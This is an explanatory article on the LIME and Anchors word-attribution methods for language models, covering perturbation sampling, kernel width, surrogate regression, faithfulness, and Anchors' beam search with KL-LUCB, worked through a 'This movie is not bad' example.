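# Word attribution with LIME and Anchors for sentiment, question answering and masked language models

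## What a word attribution explains

A word attribution explains a single output of a language model by giving each input word a number for how much it raised or lowered that output. If a model labels a film review "positive", the attribution might give "delightful" a large positive number, "slow" a negative one and "the" a number near zero. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is among the best-known methods for computing these numbers. A related method, Anchors, instead returns a short set of words, called an anchor. As long as those words stay in the text, the model's prediction almost always stays the same, even when the other words change.

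Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin presented LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) as a way to explain the predictions of any classifier. In *Anchors* (2018), they replaced LIME's list of weights with an if-then rule. LIME is still popular, according to *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026), although researchers have documented that its results can differ between runs.

Removing parts of the input and observing how the model responds is an older idea than LIME or Anchors, and it extends beyond both. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 explanation methods that work this way, including LIME. According to their analysis, three choices define each method: how it removes a part, which model behaviour it observes, and how it summarises the results for a reader. These choices are independent, so two people can run the same kind of explanation on the same sentence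 and get different numbers.

### Three kinds of model

A sentiment classifier assigns a text a probability for each of a few labels, usually "positive" and "negative". *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) illustrates the task with examples from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of labelled sentences from film reviews. The model in the illustration gives "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" a probability of 0.91 for the correct label, positive. It gives "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" only 0.18 for the correct label, negative, so it misclassifies that sentence. Explanations have to work for such errors too, since people often want an explanation because the model got something wrong.

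A question-answering system takes a question and a passage and returns an answer. In extractive question answering, the answer is a stretch of words from the passage, so the system chooses where the stretch begins and ends. Other systems generate the answer one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. In both cases, a user may want attribution scores for the words in the question, the passage, or both.

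A masked language model takes a sentence with one or more words hidden and returns, for each blank, a probability for every token in its vocabulary. BERT, the standard example, learns to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. Given "She poured the tea into a ___", the model might put most of its probability on "cup", some on "mug" and a tiny amount on each of thousands of other tokens. Developers often train a masked language model further on labelled examples to turn it into a sentiment classifier or a question-answering system, so the same underlying model can be used for all three tasks.

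### Changing the input and recording the output

LIME and Anchors treat each of these as a black-box model, querying it for outputs without using its internals. Some other methods use gradients, which measure how fast the output moves when the numbers that encode a word change very slightly. Gradients require access to the inside of the model. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, point out that many applications reach their language model only through a company's online interface, which returns only outputs. Without gradients, a method has to change the input and compare the new output with the old one. Each changed copy of the input is called a perturbed text. A word itself can't be changed very slightly, so the smallest possible change to the text is to remove a word or swap it for another.

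The comparison is simple when the model returns the same probabilities every time it receives the same text, as a classifier or a masked language model normally does. Chat models usually pick their words partly at random, so their answers differ even when the prompt stays the same. Rauba and colleagues therefore reject comparisons between single answers. Their procedure collects many answers to both the original and the altered prompt, measures how similar the answers are in meaning, and tests whether the alteration changes those similarities by more than the ordinary variation between answers.

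Any comparison also needs a target score, which is the single number or yes/no outcome from the model's output that the explanation is about. The user has to choose it before the first query, because the resulting numbers describe only that score.

| Output to explain | Target score | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| A sentiment label | Probability of one chosen label | Words that made this label more or less probable |
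| An answer to a question | Probability of the answer the model gave to the unchanged input | Words that made this answer more or less probable |
| A word in a blank | Probability of one named token | Words that made this token more or less probable at the blank |
| Any of the three, with Anchors | Yes or no: the prediction is unchanged | A set of words that is enough to keep the prediction |

For sentiment, LIME explains each label separately, and the user chooses which one to explain. With two labels whose probabilities add up to 1, a word that raises the probability of "positive" by 0.3 lowers that of "negative" by 0.3. The sign of a word's weight therefore depends on the label, and a chart of word weights can't be interpreted unless it names that label. For the suspense drama above, a user could explain either the wrong label that the model chose or the right one.

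An answer of several tokens has no single class probability. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, keep the original answer fixed and compute how probable the model finds it under each perturbed text. For an answer of ℓ tokens their score is

(1/ℓ) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token ℓ)],

where each probability depends on the perturbed text and on the answer tokens that come before. With a single token the formula reduces to the log-probability of one class, so the sentiment case is a special case of it. Fixing the exact wording has a cost. If removing a sentence leads the model to express the same answer in other words, the score drops sharply although the meaning is intact, a weakness that *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes.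 Where an interface returns only text, Monteiro Paes and colleagues score the similarity between the new answer and the original one instead.

The choice matters most for a blank, because the vocabulary holds many alternatives. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, show this with GPT-2, which predicts the next word of a text rather than a hidden one. Given "Can you stop the dog from", it continued with "barking". When they asked why the model predicted "barking", common methods usually gave the most weight to "from", which does little more than require a verb ending in "-ing". When they asked why it predicted "barking" instead of "crying", the weight moved to "dog", and with "walking" as the alternative, it moved to "stop". Only the target score differed between the three cases. In the second and third, it was the model's score for "barking"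 minus its score for the alternative.

### A small example

Ribeiro and colleagues used the sentence "This movie is not bad" to introduce Anchors. The probabilities in the following table are invented. They describe an imaginary sentiment classifier whose output depends only on the words "not" and "bad". It labels a sentence "positive" when the probability of "positive" is above 0.5.

| "not" | "bad" | Perturbed text | Probability of "positive" | Label |
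|---|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | This movie is not bad | 0.9 | positive |
| kept | removed | This movie is not | 0.4 | negative |
| removed | kept | This movie is bad | 0.1 | negative |
| removed | removed | This movie is | 0.6 | positive |

Five words, each kept or removed, allow 32 versions of the sentence. Since "This", "movie" and "is" have no effect here, the 32 versions share these four probabilities, eight versions to a row. (Some of them are not proper English, and a real model may react to that as well as to the missing word.)

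The simplest word attribution deletes one word at a time. The number for a word is the target score of the full text minus the target score of the text without that word:

- "not": 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8
- "bad": 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5
- "This", "movie" and "is": 0.9 − 0.9 = 0

Both numbers correctly measure what happens when one word is removed and the rest of the sentence stays the same. But they are misleading as a description of the classifier, because they suggest that it generally treats "bad" as a positive word. They also add up to 1.3, which is more than any probability can be, while removing both words changes the probability by only 0.3.

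Covert and colleagues also list the reverse procedure, which starts with nothing and adds one word. Starting from the bottom row of the table, adding "not" changes the probability from 0.6 to 0.4 (−0.2), and adding "bad" changes it from 0.6 to 0.1 (−0.5). Both signs are the opposite of those from one-word deletion because the effect of each word depends on the other. For example, "bad" lowers the probability by 0.5 when "not" is absent and raises it by 0.5 when "not" is present. One-word deletion cannot detect this because it uses only the first three of the four rows. LIME also uses texts with several words removed at once and fits one weight per word to all of the results.

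Real methods disagree in much the same way. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and that users should report them along with the numbers. They also warn against reading attributions as causal effects, because most attributions can be read that way only under further conditions that authors rarely state.

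### Raising the score, being sufficient, being necessary

*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two senses in which a word can be important, which a single number per word combines. A word is necessary if changing it changes the prediction. It is sufficient if the prediction stays the same as long as the word remains, whatever replaces the others. The paper's example is the sentence "I hate women" and a perfect hate-speech classifier. The word "women" should be fairly necessary, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but it should have low sufficiency, because mentioning women is not hateful in itself.

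If a group's name alone is enough to trigger the label "hateful", the classifier will also flag neutral and friendly sentences about that group. If the name is hardly necessary, the classifier may be reacting only to the angry tone, in which case it will also flag abuse that isn't aimed at a group of people. Balkır and colleagues found that measures of sufficiency and necessity correspond to these two kinds of false alarm.

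Raising the score is different from both senses. It concerns the size and direction of a change in the score, and a word can do it without ever affecting the label. For example, a word that moves the probability of "positive" from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the score but is not necessary, because the label is "positive" either way.

In the "not bad" example the three questions have three different answers:

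- Which words raised the score? Both did, by one-word deletion. Neither did, when each is added alone to the bare sentence.
- Which words are sufficient for "positive"? The pair "not" and "bad" is. Neither word is sufficient alone, since keeping "not" and removing "bad" gives 0.4, and keeping "bad" and removing "not" gives 0.1.
- Which words are necessary for "positive"? Each of them is, if the other stays. Removing both at once brings the probability back to 0.6, and the label is "positive" again.

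As the last answer shows, we have to specify what else may change before we can call a word necessary, and the same is true before we call a set of words sufficient. In Anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues do this by calling a set of words an anchor if the prediction stays the same with at least a chosen probability, 0.95 in their paper, while the other words vary in a specified way. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) credits Dabkowski and Gal with pairing two searches, one for the smallest region of an input that preserves a prediction and one for the smallest region whose removal prevents it. Anchors does only the first kind of search, so a word outside the anchor may still have raised the score.

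The yes/no target also discards the size of the change. Deleting "not" and deleting "bad" both count only as a changed prediction, so the difference between 0.8 and 0.5 is lost.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be convincing but wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its prediction. The paper describes an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations, even though the highlighted words would have nothing to do with how the model works.

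The opposite case, an explanation that is faithful but looks implausible, is just as common in practice and more useful. An explanation that lists irrelevant words looks implausible, but if the model does rely on those words, the explanation is faithful and the fault lies with the model. Ribeiro and colleagues compared two classifiers that sort documents into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The one with the higher accuracy on held-out data was much worse, which became easy to see once explanations showed which words it relied on.

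For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness. Anyone who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Correct labels don't help either, because they record what the model should have done. Testing faithfulness therefore requires further queries to the model.

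Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that every display that colours words by importance assumes the words contribute independently of one another. The "not bad" classifier violates this assumption, so no single number per word can be fully faithful to that classifier. Because any explanation simplifies the model and will be wrong somewhere, they propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of inputs, rather than dismissing these displays as worthless. In their example, a method might be faithful enough for the sentiment of film reviews but fail on some question-answering task.

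## Computing word weights with LIME

LIME computes one weight per word by fitting a linear model, the surrogate, to the black-box model's scores on many perturbed versions of the text. The user supplies the text to explain and a function that returns the target score for any text. The surrogate's word weights are the explanation.

### The procedure step by step

For a text with d distinct words, LIME's default procedure has seven steps:

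1. Split the text into words and list the d distinct ones.
2. Draw a number s from 1 to d, each equally likely, and pick s of the listed words at random.
3. Delete the picked words wherever they occur. Record the result as a presence vector, with a 1 for each word that remains and a 0 for each deleted word.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 4,999 perturbed texts, add the original text, and query the model for the target score of all 5,000.
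5. Give each text a sample weight between 0 and 1, which is larger the closer the text is to the original.
6. Fit the surrogate to the 5,000 scores, so that texts with larger sample weights count for more.
7. Show the words with the largest word weights, whether positive or negative.

Suppose step 2 picks "This" and "bad" from "This movie is not bad". The perturbed text is then "movie is not", and its presence vector is (0, 1, 1, 1, 0). If "good" occurs ten times in a long review, it has a single entry in the vector, and LIME removes all ten occurrences together.

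The sample weight in step 5 comes from the locality kernel:

π = exp(−D² / (2ν²))

Here D is the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle) between the text's presence vector and the original's, which contains only ones, and ν is the kernel width. A text that keeps k of the d distinct words has D = 1 − √(k/d). "Movie is not" keeps three of the five words, so D is about 0.23 and the sample weight is 0.67 at the default width of 0.25.

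In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) point out that a sample's weight depends only on how many words are missing. If the original is "This movie is not bad", the samples "This movie is bad" and "movie is not bad" therefore get the same weight, although only the first reverses the meaning.

The surrogate adds up the weights of the words that are present:

g(z) = β₀ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + β_d z_d

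Each z is an entry of the presence vector, each β after the first is a word weight, and β₀, the intercept, is the surrogate's score for an empty text. LIME chooses the β values that minimise

Σ π × (model's score − g(z))² + λ × (β₁² + … + β_d²),

where the sum runs over all 5,000 texts. This is a weighted ridge regression, meaning least squares with a penalty λ on large word weights. At the default λ = 1 the penalty hardly matters, according to Mardaoui and Garreau, because the first term grows with the number of texts and the second only with the number of words. It matters more for a user who cuts the sample to save queries. With 200 texts, the same penalty shrinks the word weights by several per cent.

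The 5,000 queries account for most of the computation. Ribeiro and colleagues took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) with 1,000 trees. A large language model takes much longer to process 5,000 texts. However, LIME can reuse the perturbed texts and model outputs for every label, so explaining a second label requires no further queries.

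### The defaults and the current code

| Setting | Default | Name in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Texts in the fit, including the original | 5,000 | num_samples |
| Kernel width ν | 0.25, written as 25 | kernel_width |
| Distance | Cosine | distance_metric |
| Words shown | At most 10 | num_features |
| Repeated words | One shared weight | bow |
| Surrogate | Ridge regression with λ = 1 | model_regressor |

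These values match the official reference for the LIME package. Except for λ, which comes from Mardaoui and Garreau, they also match a copy of the source code on uithub, a site that displays code repositories as plain text. The code multiplies the cosine distance by 100 before applying the kernel, so a width of 0.25 appears there as 25. A user who enters 0.25 gets a kernel a hundred times too narrow, in which practically only the original text counts.

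The settings are unlikely to have changed recently. piwheels' *lime* lists version 0.2.0.1, from June 2020, as the package's latest release, and Ecosyste.ms' *Lime* dates the repository's last change to July 2024.

The code differs from the 2016 paper in two ways. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote the kernel as exp(−D²/σ²), without the factor 2, so the code's width of 0.25 corresponds to σ ≈ 0.35 in the paper's formula. They also used Lasso, a regression that sets many weights to exactly zero, to choose which words to show. The package offers Lasso as an option, but its default method depends on how many words the user asks for. For up to six words, it builds the list one word at a time, each time adding the word that most improves the fit. For more than six, it fits all words at once and keeps those with the largest absolute weights. After selecting the words, the package refits the surrogate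 using only those words, so a word's weight can change when the user asks for a longer or shorter list.

Some of LIME's defaults suit classifiers that ignore word order better than they suit language models. By default, LIME gives the two occurrences of "not" in "not good, not bad" one shared weight. The package's documentation recommends switching this off only for classifiers that use word order, as BERT and other language models do. Each occurrence then gets its own weight, and LIME replaces removed words with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ" instead of deleting them, so the weights also depend on how the placeholder affects the model's output.

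LIME's default text splitting can also break up negated contractions. It cuts at every character that is not a letter, digit or underscore, so "isn't" becomes "isn" and "t", and LIME can delete one part without the other. Users can avoid this by supplying their own splitting function.

### How wide "local" is

Most of the perturbed texts are not very similar to the original, despite the "local" in LIME's name. For a text with d distinct words, every number of deletions from 1 to d is equally likely, so LIME removes (d + 1)/2 distinct words on average, slightly more than half. If the text has 30 distinct words, about 167 of the 5,000 perturbed texts lack exactly one of them, and about as many are empty.

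The kernel is supposed to correct for this by giving distant texts less influence. How far it does so depends on ν:

| Distinct words removed | Sample weight, ν = 0.1 | Sample weight, ν = 0.25 (default) | Sample weight, ν = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 75% | below 0.001 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| 90% | below 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.79 |

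At the default width, a text with half its words missing still has half the original's influence on the fit. Even after weighting, the texts in the fit lack about 30% of the original's distinct words on average. A LIME weight therefore describes how much a word matters across many incomplete versions of the sentence, which can differ greatly from the effect of deleting that word from the full sentence.

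### The "not bad" sentence

The imaginary classifier from the previous section gives "This movie is not bad" a 0.9 probability of being positive. That probability depends only on "not" and "bad", so four texts are enough to show how the surrogate works. The table gives the classifier's probabilities and two surrogates fitted to them without a ridge penalty. The first surrogate uses the same sample weight for all four texts. The second uses 1 for the full text, 0.5 for each text missing one of the two words and 0.1 for the text missing both.

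| Text | Classifier | Surrogate, equal weights | Surrogate, weights 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| This movie is not bad | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| This movie is not | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| This movie is bad | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| This movie is | 0.6 | 0.35 | −0.07 |
| Weight of "not" | | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Weight of "bad" | | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Intercept | | 0.35 | −0.07 |

With equal weights, the calculation uses only averages. The two texts with "not" average 0.65 and the two without it average 0.35, so "not" gets 0.30. The two texts with "bad" average 0.5, as do the two without it, so "bad" gets 0. A reader would conclude that "bad" is irrelevant, although deleting it from the full sentence changes the label.

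With the second set of sample weights, "not" doubles to 0.60 and "bad" rises to 0.30. The classifier and its four outputs are the same as before. To see where the difference comes from, write the classifier as a formula, with each word standing for 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not:

probability = 0.6 − 0.2 × "not" − 0.5 × "bad" + 1.0 × ("not" × "bad")

The last term is an interaction that adds 1.0 only when both words are present. The surrogate has no such term, so the fit spreads its effect over the two word weights and the intercept, in proportions that depend on the sample weights. With equal sample weights, each word receives 0.5 of it, which gives −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.30 for "not" and −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 for "bad". With the second set, each word receives 0.8, which gives 0.60 and 0.30. If the text with both words missing had no influence on the fit, each word would receive the full 1.0, and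 the results would be 0.8 and 0.5, the same as from one-word deletion.

The documentation in the LIME repository suggests subtracting words' weights from the model's probability to predict what happens when those words are removed. In its example, a classifier gives a document a 0.57 probability of being about atheism, and the words "Host" and "NNTP" have weights of 0.14 and 0.12 for that label. Without them, the probability should be close to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. This method fails for the "not bad" classifier with the second surrogate's weights. Removing both words should give 0.9 − 0.60 − 0.30 = 0, but the classifier returns 0.6.

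LIME also reports how well the surrogate fits, using R², the share of the variation in the model's scores that the surrogate reproduces. R² is 0.26 with equal weights and 0.71 with the second set, but the second surrogate's prediction for the text without "not" and "bad" is still off by 0.67. Its R² is higher because that text now has very little weight. Comparing R² between kernel widths can therefore mislead, since each width weights the texts differently. A low R² is still a useful warning. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the original text, and they propose showing users an estimate of the fit.

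The actual LIME algorithm can remove any of the five words, including the three that have no effect here. In a very large sample at the default width, "not" gets about 0.45, "bad" about 0.15 and each of "This", "movie" and "is" about −0.04. With an extremely wide kernel, where all perturbed texts count equally, "not" gets 0.25 and the other four words get −0.05 each. Widening the kernel alone therefore changes "bad" from a word that supports the positive label to one that opposes it.

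The small negative weights of the other three words are a side effect of the interaction. They help the surrogate approximate scores that it cannot match exactly. A small weight is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the word at all.

### Choosing the kernel width

The same reversal happens with a real review. Mardaoui and Garreau found that the weight of the word "came" was negative at kernel widths near ν = 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects. The developers of ELI5, a Python library with its own version of LIME, also warn that changing the neighbourhood size can produce opposite explanations.

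Both results for "came" can be correct, because a narrow kernel describes the model's behaviour when a few words are missing and a wide kernel describes it when many are. The narrow kernel is more relevant to someone who wants to know which small edits would change a prediction. But it also leaves fewer texts with any real influence, so chance has a larger effect on the word weights. At ν = 0.1, about five sixths of the sampled texts for a review with 30 distinct words have sample weights below 0.6.

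A user can check whether the kernel width matters for a particular explanation without querying the model again. The kernel is applied only after the model has returned its scores, so a user who stores the presence vectors and scores can refit the surrogate at several widths. If a word keeps its sign and approximate rank from, say, 0.1 to 1, the conclusion does not depend on the width. If the sign flips, as with "came", the word's effect depends on how much of the surrounding text is missing. Either way, anyone who publishes LIME weights should also publish the kernel width.

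### What the weights converge to

LIME samples texts at random, so its weights vary between runs. As the number of texts grows, they settle on fixed values that depend only on the model, the text and the settings. Mardaoui and Garreau derived a formula for these limits, leaving out the final selection of words. For a long text and a very wide kernel, the formula becomes short enough to read. In the version that Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, use, the weight of word j is

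3 × (average score of the texts that contain word j − average of that same quantity over all d words).

A word thus gets a high weight if the model's score is higher in texts that contain it than in texts that contain a typical word. This comparison is necessary because LIME removes more words from some texts than from others. Any given word is present in about half of the perturbed texts, but among the texts that contain "movie", any other given word is present in about two thirds, since those texts tend to have lost fewer words. Without the comparison, the weight of "movie" would include the effects of other words that tend to be present with it.

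If a model returns 1 when "good" is present and 0 otherwise, its average score is 1 for texts that contain "good" and two thirds for texts that contain any other given word. In a long text, the formula gives 3 × (1 − 2/3) = 1 for "good" and 3 × (2/3 − 2/3) = 0 for every other word, which correctly explains the model.

The limits are also additive, so if a model's score is the sum of two other scores, each word's weight is the sum of its weights for those two scores. A random forest averages many decision trees, so its explanation is the average of its trees' explanations. The same property applies to the contrastive target scores of the previous section. A user can explain why a model preferred "barking" to "crying" by explaining each token's score separately and subtracting one set of weights from the other. This works as long as both explanations use the same perturbed texts and neither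 drops any words.

### Tests on models with known answers

Nobody knows in advance what the correct word weights are for a neural language model. Mardaoui and Garreau therefore worked out what LIME returns for simpler models, where anyone can see how the model makes its predictions.

One of these is a decision tree that returns 1 if a review contains "food" or both "about" and "everything". LIME gives these three words clearly positive weights and all other words weights near zero. For a wide kernel and a long text, the formulas give "food" a weight of about 0.7 and the other two words about 0.2 each. In 100 runs with the default settings on a restaurant review with 35 distinct words, the weights closely matched the theory's predictions for those settings.

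The formulas also show that if a model returns 1 only when p particular words are all present, each of them gets a weight of about 6/((p + 1)(p + 2)), apart from small terms that shrink as the text gets longer. The weight is 1 for a single word, 0.5 for two words, 0.3 for three and 0.14 for five. Deleting any one of the five words from the full text would lower the score from 1 to 0, yet the chart would show five short bars. The weights are small because most perturbed texts lack at least one of the other words, and in those texts the remaining words make no difference. Short bars can therefore mean that the model depends on a whole phrase.

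The other test concerns linear models that use TF-IDF, a measure of how characteristic a word is of a document. The calculation multiplies the number of times the word occurs in the document by log((N + 1)/(N_w + 1)) + 1, where N is the number of documents in the collection and N_w is the number that contain the word. This factor is larger for words that appear in fewer documents. The calculation then divides all the products for a document by the same number, so that the squares of the document's TF-IDF values add up to 1. "The" gets a low value relative to its frequency because nearly every document contains it.

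A linear model multiplies each word's TF-IDF value by a coefficient and adds up the results. For such a model, Mardaoui and Garreau found that

LIME weight ≈ 1.36 × coefficient × TF-IDF value.

A word with a coefficient of 2 and a TF-IDF value of 0.3 contributes 0.6 to the model's score, but LIME gives it a weight of about 0.82. LIME ranks the words correctly while overstating their contributions by about 36%. When it deletes words, the division at the end of the TF-IDF calculation raises the values of the remaining words, so each appears to contribute more than it does in the intact text. The derivation assumes an extremely wide kernel, but the result also matched 100 runs at the default width on a text with 29 distinct words.

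These results show that LIME does not produce nonsense for simple models. They are less informative about models with strong interactions between words, because a linear surrogate cannot fully capture those interactions.

### How many samples are enough

Mardaoui and Garreau also proved that the weights come close to their limits once the sample is large enough. For a score between 0 and 1, and leaving aside constant factors, the number of texts that guarantees this is at least

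d⁹ × e^(10/ν²),

with a further factor that grows as the user demands more precision. For 30 distinct words and the default width, this exceeds 10⁸². Even at ν = 1, it is above 10¹⁷.

Running that many queries is impractical, but the experiments suggest that fewer are enough, since 5,000 texts brought the weights close to their predicted values. The bound is so large because it has to hold for every model with scores in the given range, including the least favourable ones. It is useful for showing that longer texts and narrower kernels need more samples, but it cannot be used to determine whether 1,000 texts are enough for a particular review. That requires repeated runs on the review, which are part of the testing with small edits described in a later section.

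### Models that use attention

BERT and most other current language models use attention. An attention layer computes a vector, called the value, for each token, and a positive attention weight that determines how much of this vector enters the result. Several such calculations, called heads, run in parallel. Because attention weights are easy to extract from a model whose internals are accessible, many researchers have used them as explanations.

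Lopardo and colleagues compared these attention weights with LIME for a small sentiment classifier that has one attention layer with several heads, followed by a linear layer that produces the score. Instead of closing the gap, their version of LIME puts a placeholder token where a deleted word was. For long texts and a wide kernel, they found that a word's LIME weight is approximately

1.5 × (the word's contribution to the score − the placeholder's contribution at the same position),

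averaged over the heads. A contribution here is the attention weight multiplied by the effect that the value has on the score after the final layer.

The formula includes information that attention weights leave out. Attention weights are always positive, so they cannot distinguish a word that makes a review sound good from one that makes it sound bad. They also do not reflect the final layer. If that layer cancels a token's value, the token has no direct effect on the score, however much attention it receives. Its LIME weight is then close to zero, provided the placeholder also contributes nothing. In one of the paper's examples, both common ways of combining the attention heads ranked "popular" as the most important word, but no other method did. Every method marked "questionable" as important, but only LIME and one gradient method showed that the word counted against a positive label.

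LIME compares each word with the placeholder that replaces it, so a word that contributes as much as the placeholder gets a weight near zero, even if that contribution is large. Changing the placeholder can therefore change the weights.

The proof assumes that every token in the text is different and that each token is a whole word, but real language models often split a word into several tokens. In the experiments, the formula was still reasonably accurate for reviews with repeated words. Its main limitation is that it covers only a single layer. In a model with many layers, the approximation errors can accumulate from one layer to the next, and Lopardo and colleagues leave extending the formula to such models for future work.

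## Finding sufficient words with Anchors

LIME's surrogate could not represent "not" and "bad" acting together in "This movie is not bad". Anchors avoids this problem because it returns a rule, which can list both words.

### Precision, coverage and the definition of an anchor

A rule A is a set of words from the text to explain. A perturbed text satisfies the rule if it still contains all of these words. Ribeiro and colleagues judge a rule by two numbers:

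- The precision, prec(A), is the probability that a perturbed text that satisfies the rule gets the same label as the original.
- The coverage, cov(A), is the probability that a perturbed text satisfies the rule in the first place.

An exact precision would require a query for every possible perturbed text. Anchors estimates it from a sample instead, so the definition has to allow for an unlucky sample. A rule is an anchor if

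P(prec(A) ≥ t) ≥ 1 − δ,

where t is the required precision and δ is the accepted risk that the rule's true precision is below t. If several rules qualify, the best one is the rule with the largest coverage.

Ribeiro and colleagues set t to 0.95, so the label may change in up to one in twenty of the perturbed texts that contain the anchor. They set δ to 0.05, which allows a risk of up to 5% that the sample was misleading and the label changes more often than that.

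The definition needs the preference for coverage because the complete text is always an anchor. It leaves nothing to vary, so the label can't change, but it is useless as an explanation. Adding a word to a rule can never raise its coverage, so the preference favours short rules.

The imaginary "not bad" classifier illustrates the two numbers. It outputs "positive" if "not" and "bad" are both present or both absent, and "negative" if only one is present. Suppose Anchors keeps each word outside the rule with probability one half and otherwise replaces it with a placeholder that has no effect on the classifier.

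| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.5 | 1 |
| "not" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "bad" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "movie" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "not", "bad" | 1 | 0.25 |
| "not", "bad", "movie" | 1 | 0.125 |

With the empty rule, the four combinations of "not" and "bad" are equally likely, and two of them give "positive". If the rule fixes "not", the label depends on whether "bad" remains, which again happens half the time. Fixing both words makes the label certain. Adding "movie" only halves the coverage, so the anchor is "not" and "bad".

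### The search

A text of 30 words has more than a billion possible rules. Anchors therefore builds rules up one word at a time:

1. Start from the empty rule.
2. Form the candidates for this round by adding one word to each rule kept from the previous round.
3. For each candidate, generate perturbed texts that keep its words, and record whether the model's label stays the same.
4. Keep the B candidates with the highest estimated precision.
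5. If the lower confidence bound on the precision of a kept rule is above t, the rule is an anchor. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

Once the search has found an anchor, it considers only candidates with larger coverage. If every word has the same chance of being kept, coverage depends only on the number of words in the rule. Longer rules then can't have larger coverage, so the search ends after the first round that finds an anchor.

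With B = 1, this is a greedy search, which keeps only one rule in each round and can't undo a choice. This is risky for the "not bad" sentence. In the first round, all five one-word rules have a precision of 0.5, so no single word helps and sampling noise decides which one the search keeps. If it keeps "not" or "bad", the next round finds the pair, but if it keeps "movie", the final rule will contain that word even though the classifier ignores it. If each word is equally likely to win a tie, the greedy search returns exactly "not" and "bad" in 40% of runs and the whole sentence in 10%.

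Ribeiro and colleagues use a beam search with B = 10, which keeps ten rules in each round, so all five one-word rules survive the first round here. The second round compares all ten pairs, and "not" with "bad" has a precision of 1, against 0.5 for the rest. The search can find this pair even if neither word stands out by itself, as long as one of them stays in the beam until the other is added.

Beam search can still fail on a longer text. If the sentence had 30 words and 28 of them had no effect on the classifier, all 30 candidates would tie in the first round, and the beam would keep ten of them roughly at random. The chance that it drops both "not" and "bad" is 44%. Later rounds can add them back, but every rule then contains at least one irrelevant word. A wider beam makes this less likely but requires more queries.

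### How KL-LUCB chooses the next query

Most of the computation goes into estimating precision. Testing every candidate rule with the same number of queries would waste many queries on clearly bad rules. Anchors decides which candidates to test further using KL-LUCB, an algorithm from *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection* (Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan, 2013).

The algorithm belongs to a family of methods for "bandit" problems, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payout rates and wants to find the best one with as few coins as possible. In Anchors, each candidate rule corresponds to a machine and each query to a coin. A payout corresponds to the perturbed text getting the original label, so the payout rate is the rule's precision.

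KL-LUCB keeps a confidence interval for the precision of every candidate. To find the single best rule, it repeats the following steps:

1. Take the leader, the candidate with the highest observed precision.
2. Among the others, take the rival, the candidate whose interval reaches highest.
3. Query the model on one new perturbed text for each of the two and update their intervals.
4. Stop when the rival's upper bound is no more than a tolerance ε above the leader's lower bound.

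A candidate that is clearly worse soon has a low upper bound and gets no further queries. To find the best ten, the algorithm compares the most doubtful candidate currently in the top ten with the most promising one outside the top ten. Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan compared this kind of "smart sampling" with "racing", which samples all remaining candidates equally and eliminates the weak ones. They found strong evidence in favour of smart sampling.

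Ribeiro and colleagues set the tolerance ε to 0.1. When the search keeps one rule, there is at least a 95% probability that the rule's true precision is within 0.1 of the best candidate's. The tolerance lets the algorithm stop when rules tie, since no number of queries can separate two rules of equal precision. It applies only to choosing which rules to keep. To decide whether a rule is an anchor, the search continues sampling until the rule's whole interval lies above or below t.

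The "KL" stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. For a yes/no outcome with probability p or q it is

kl(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If a share p of n perturbed texts kept the label, a simple version of the interval contains every q for which n × kl(p, q) is at most log(1/δ). The table below uses this version to show how many perturbed texts are needed to decide whether one rule reaches a precision of 0.95, with δ = 0.05.

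| Observed precision | Texts needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 59 | Accept |
| 0.99 | about 120 | Accept |
| 0.96 | about 2,700 | Accept |
| 0.90 | about 145 | Reject |
| 0.50 | 4 | Reject |

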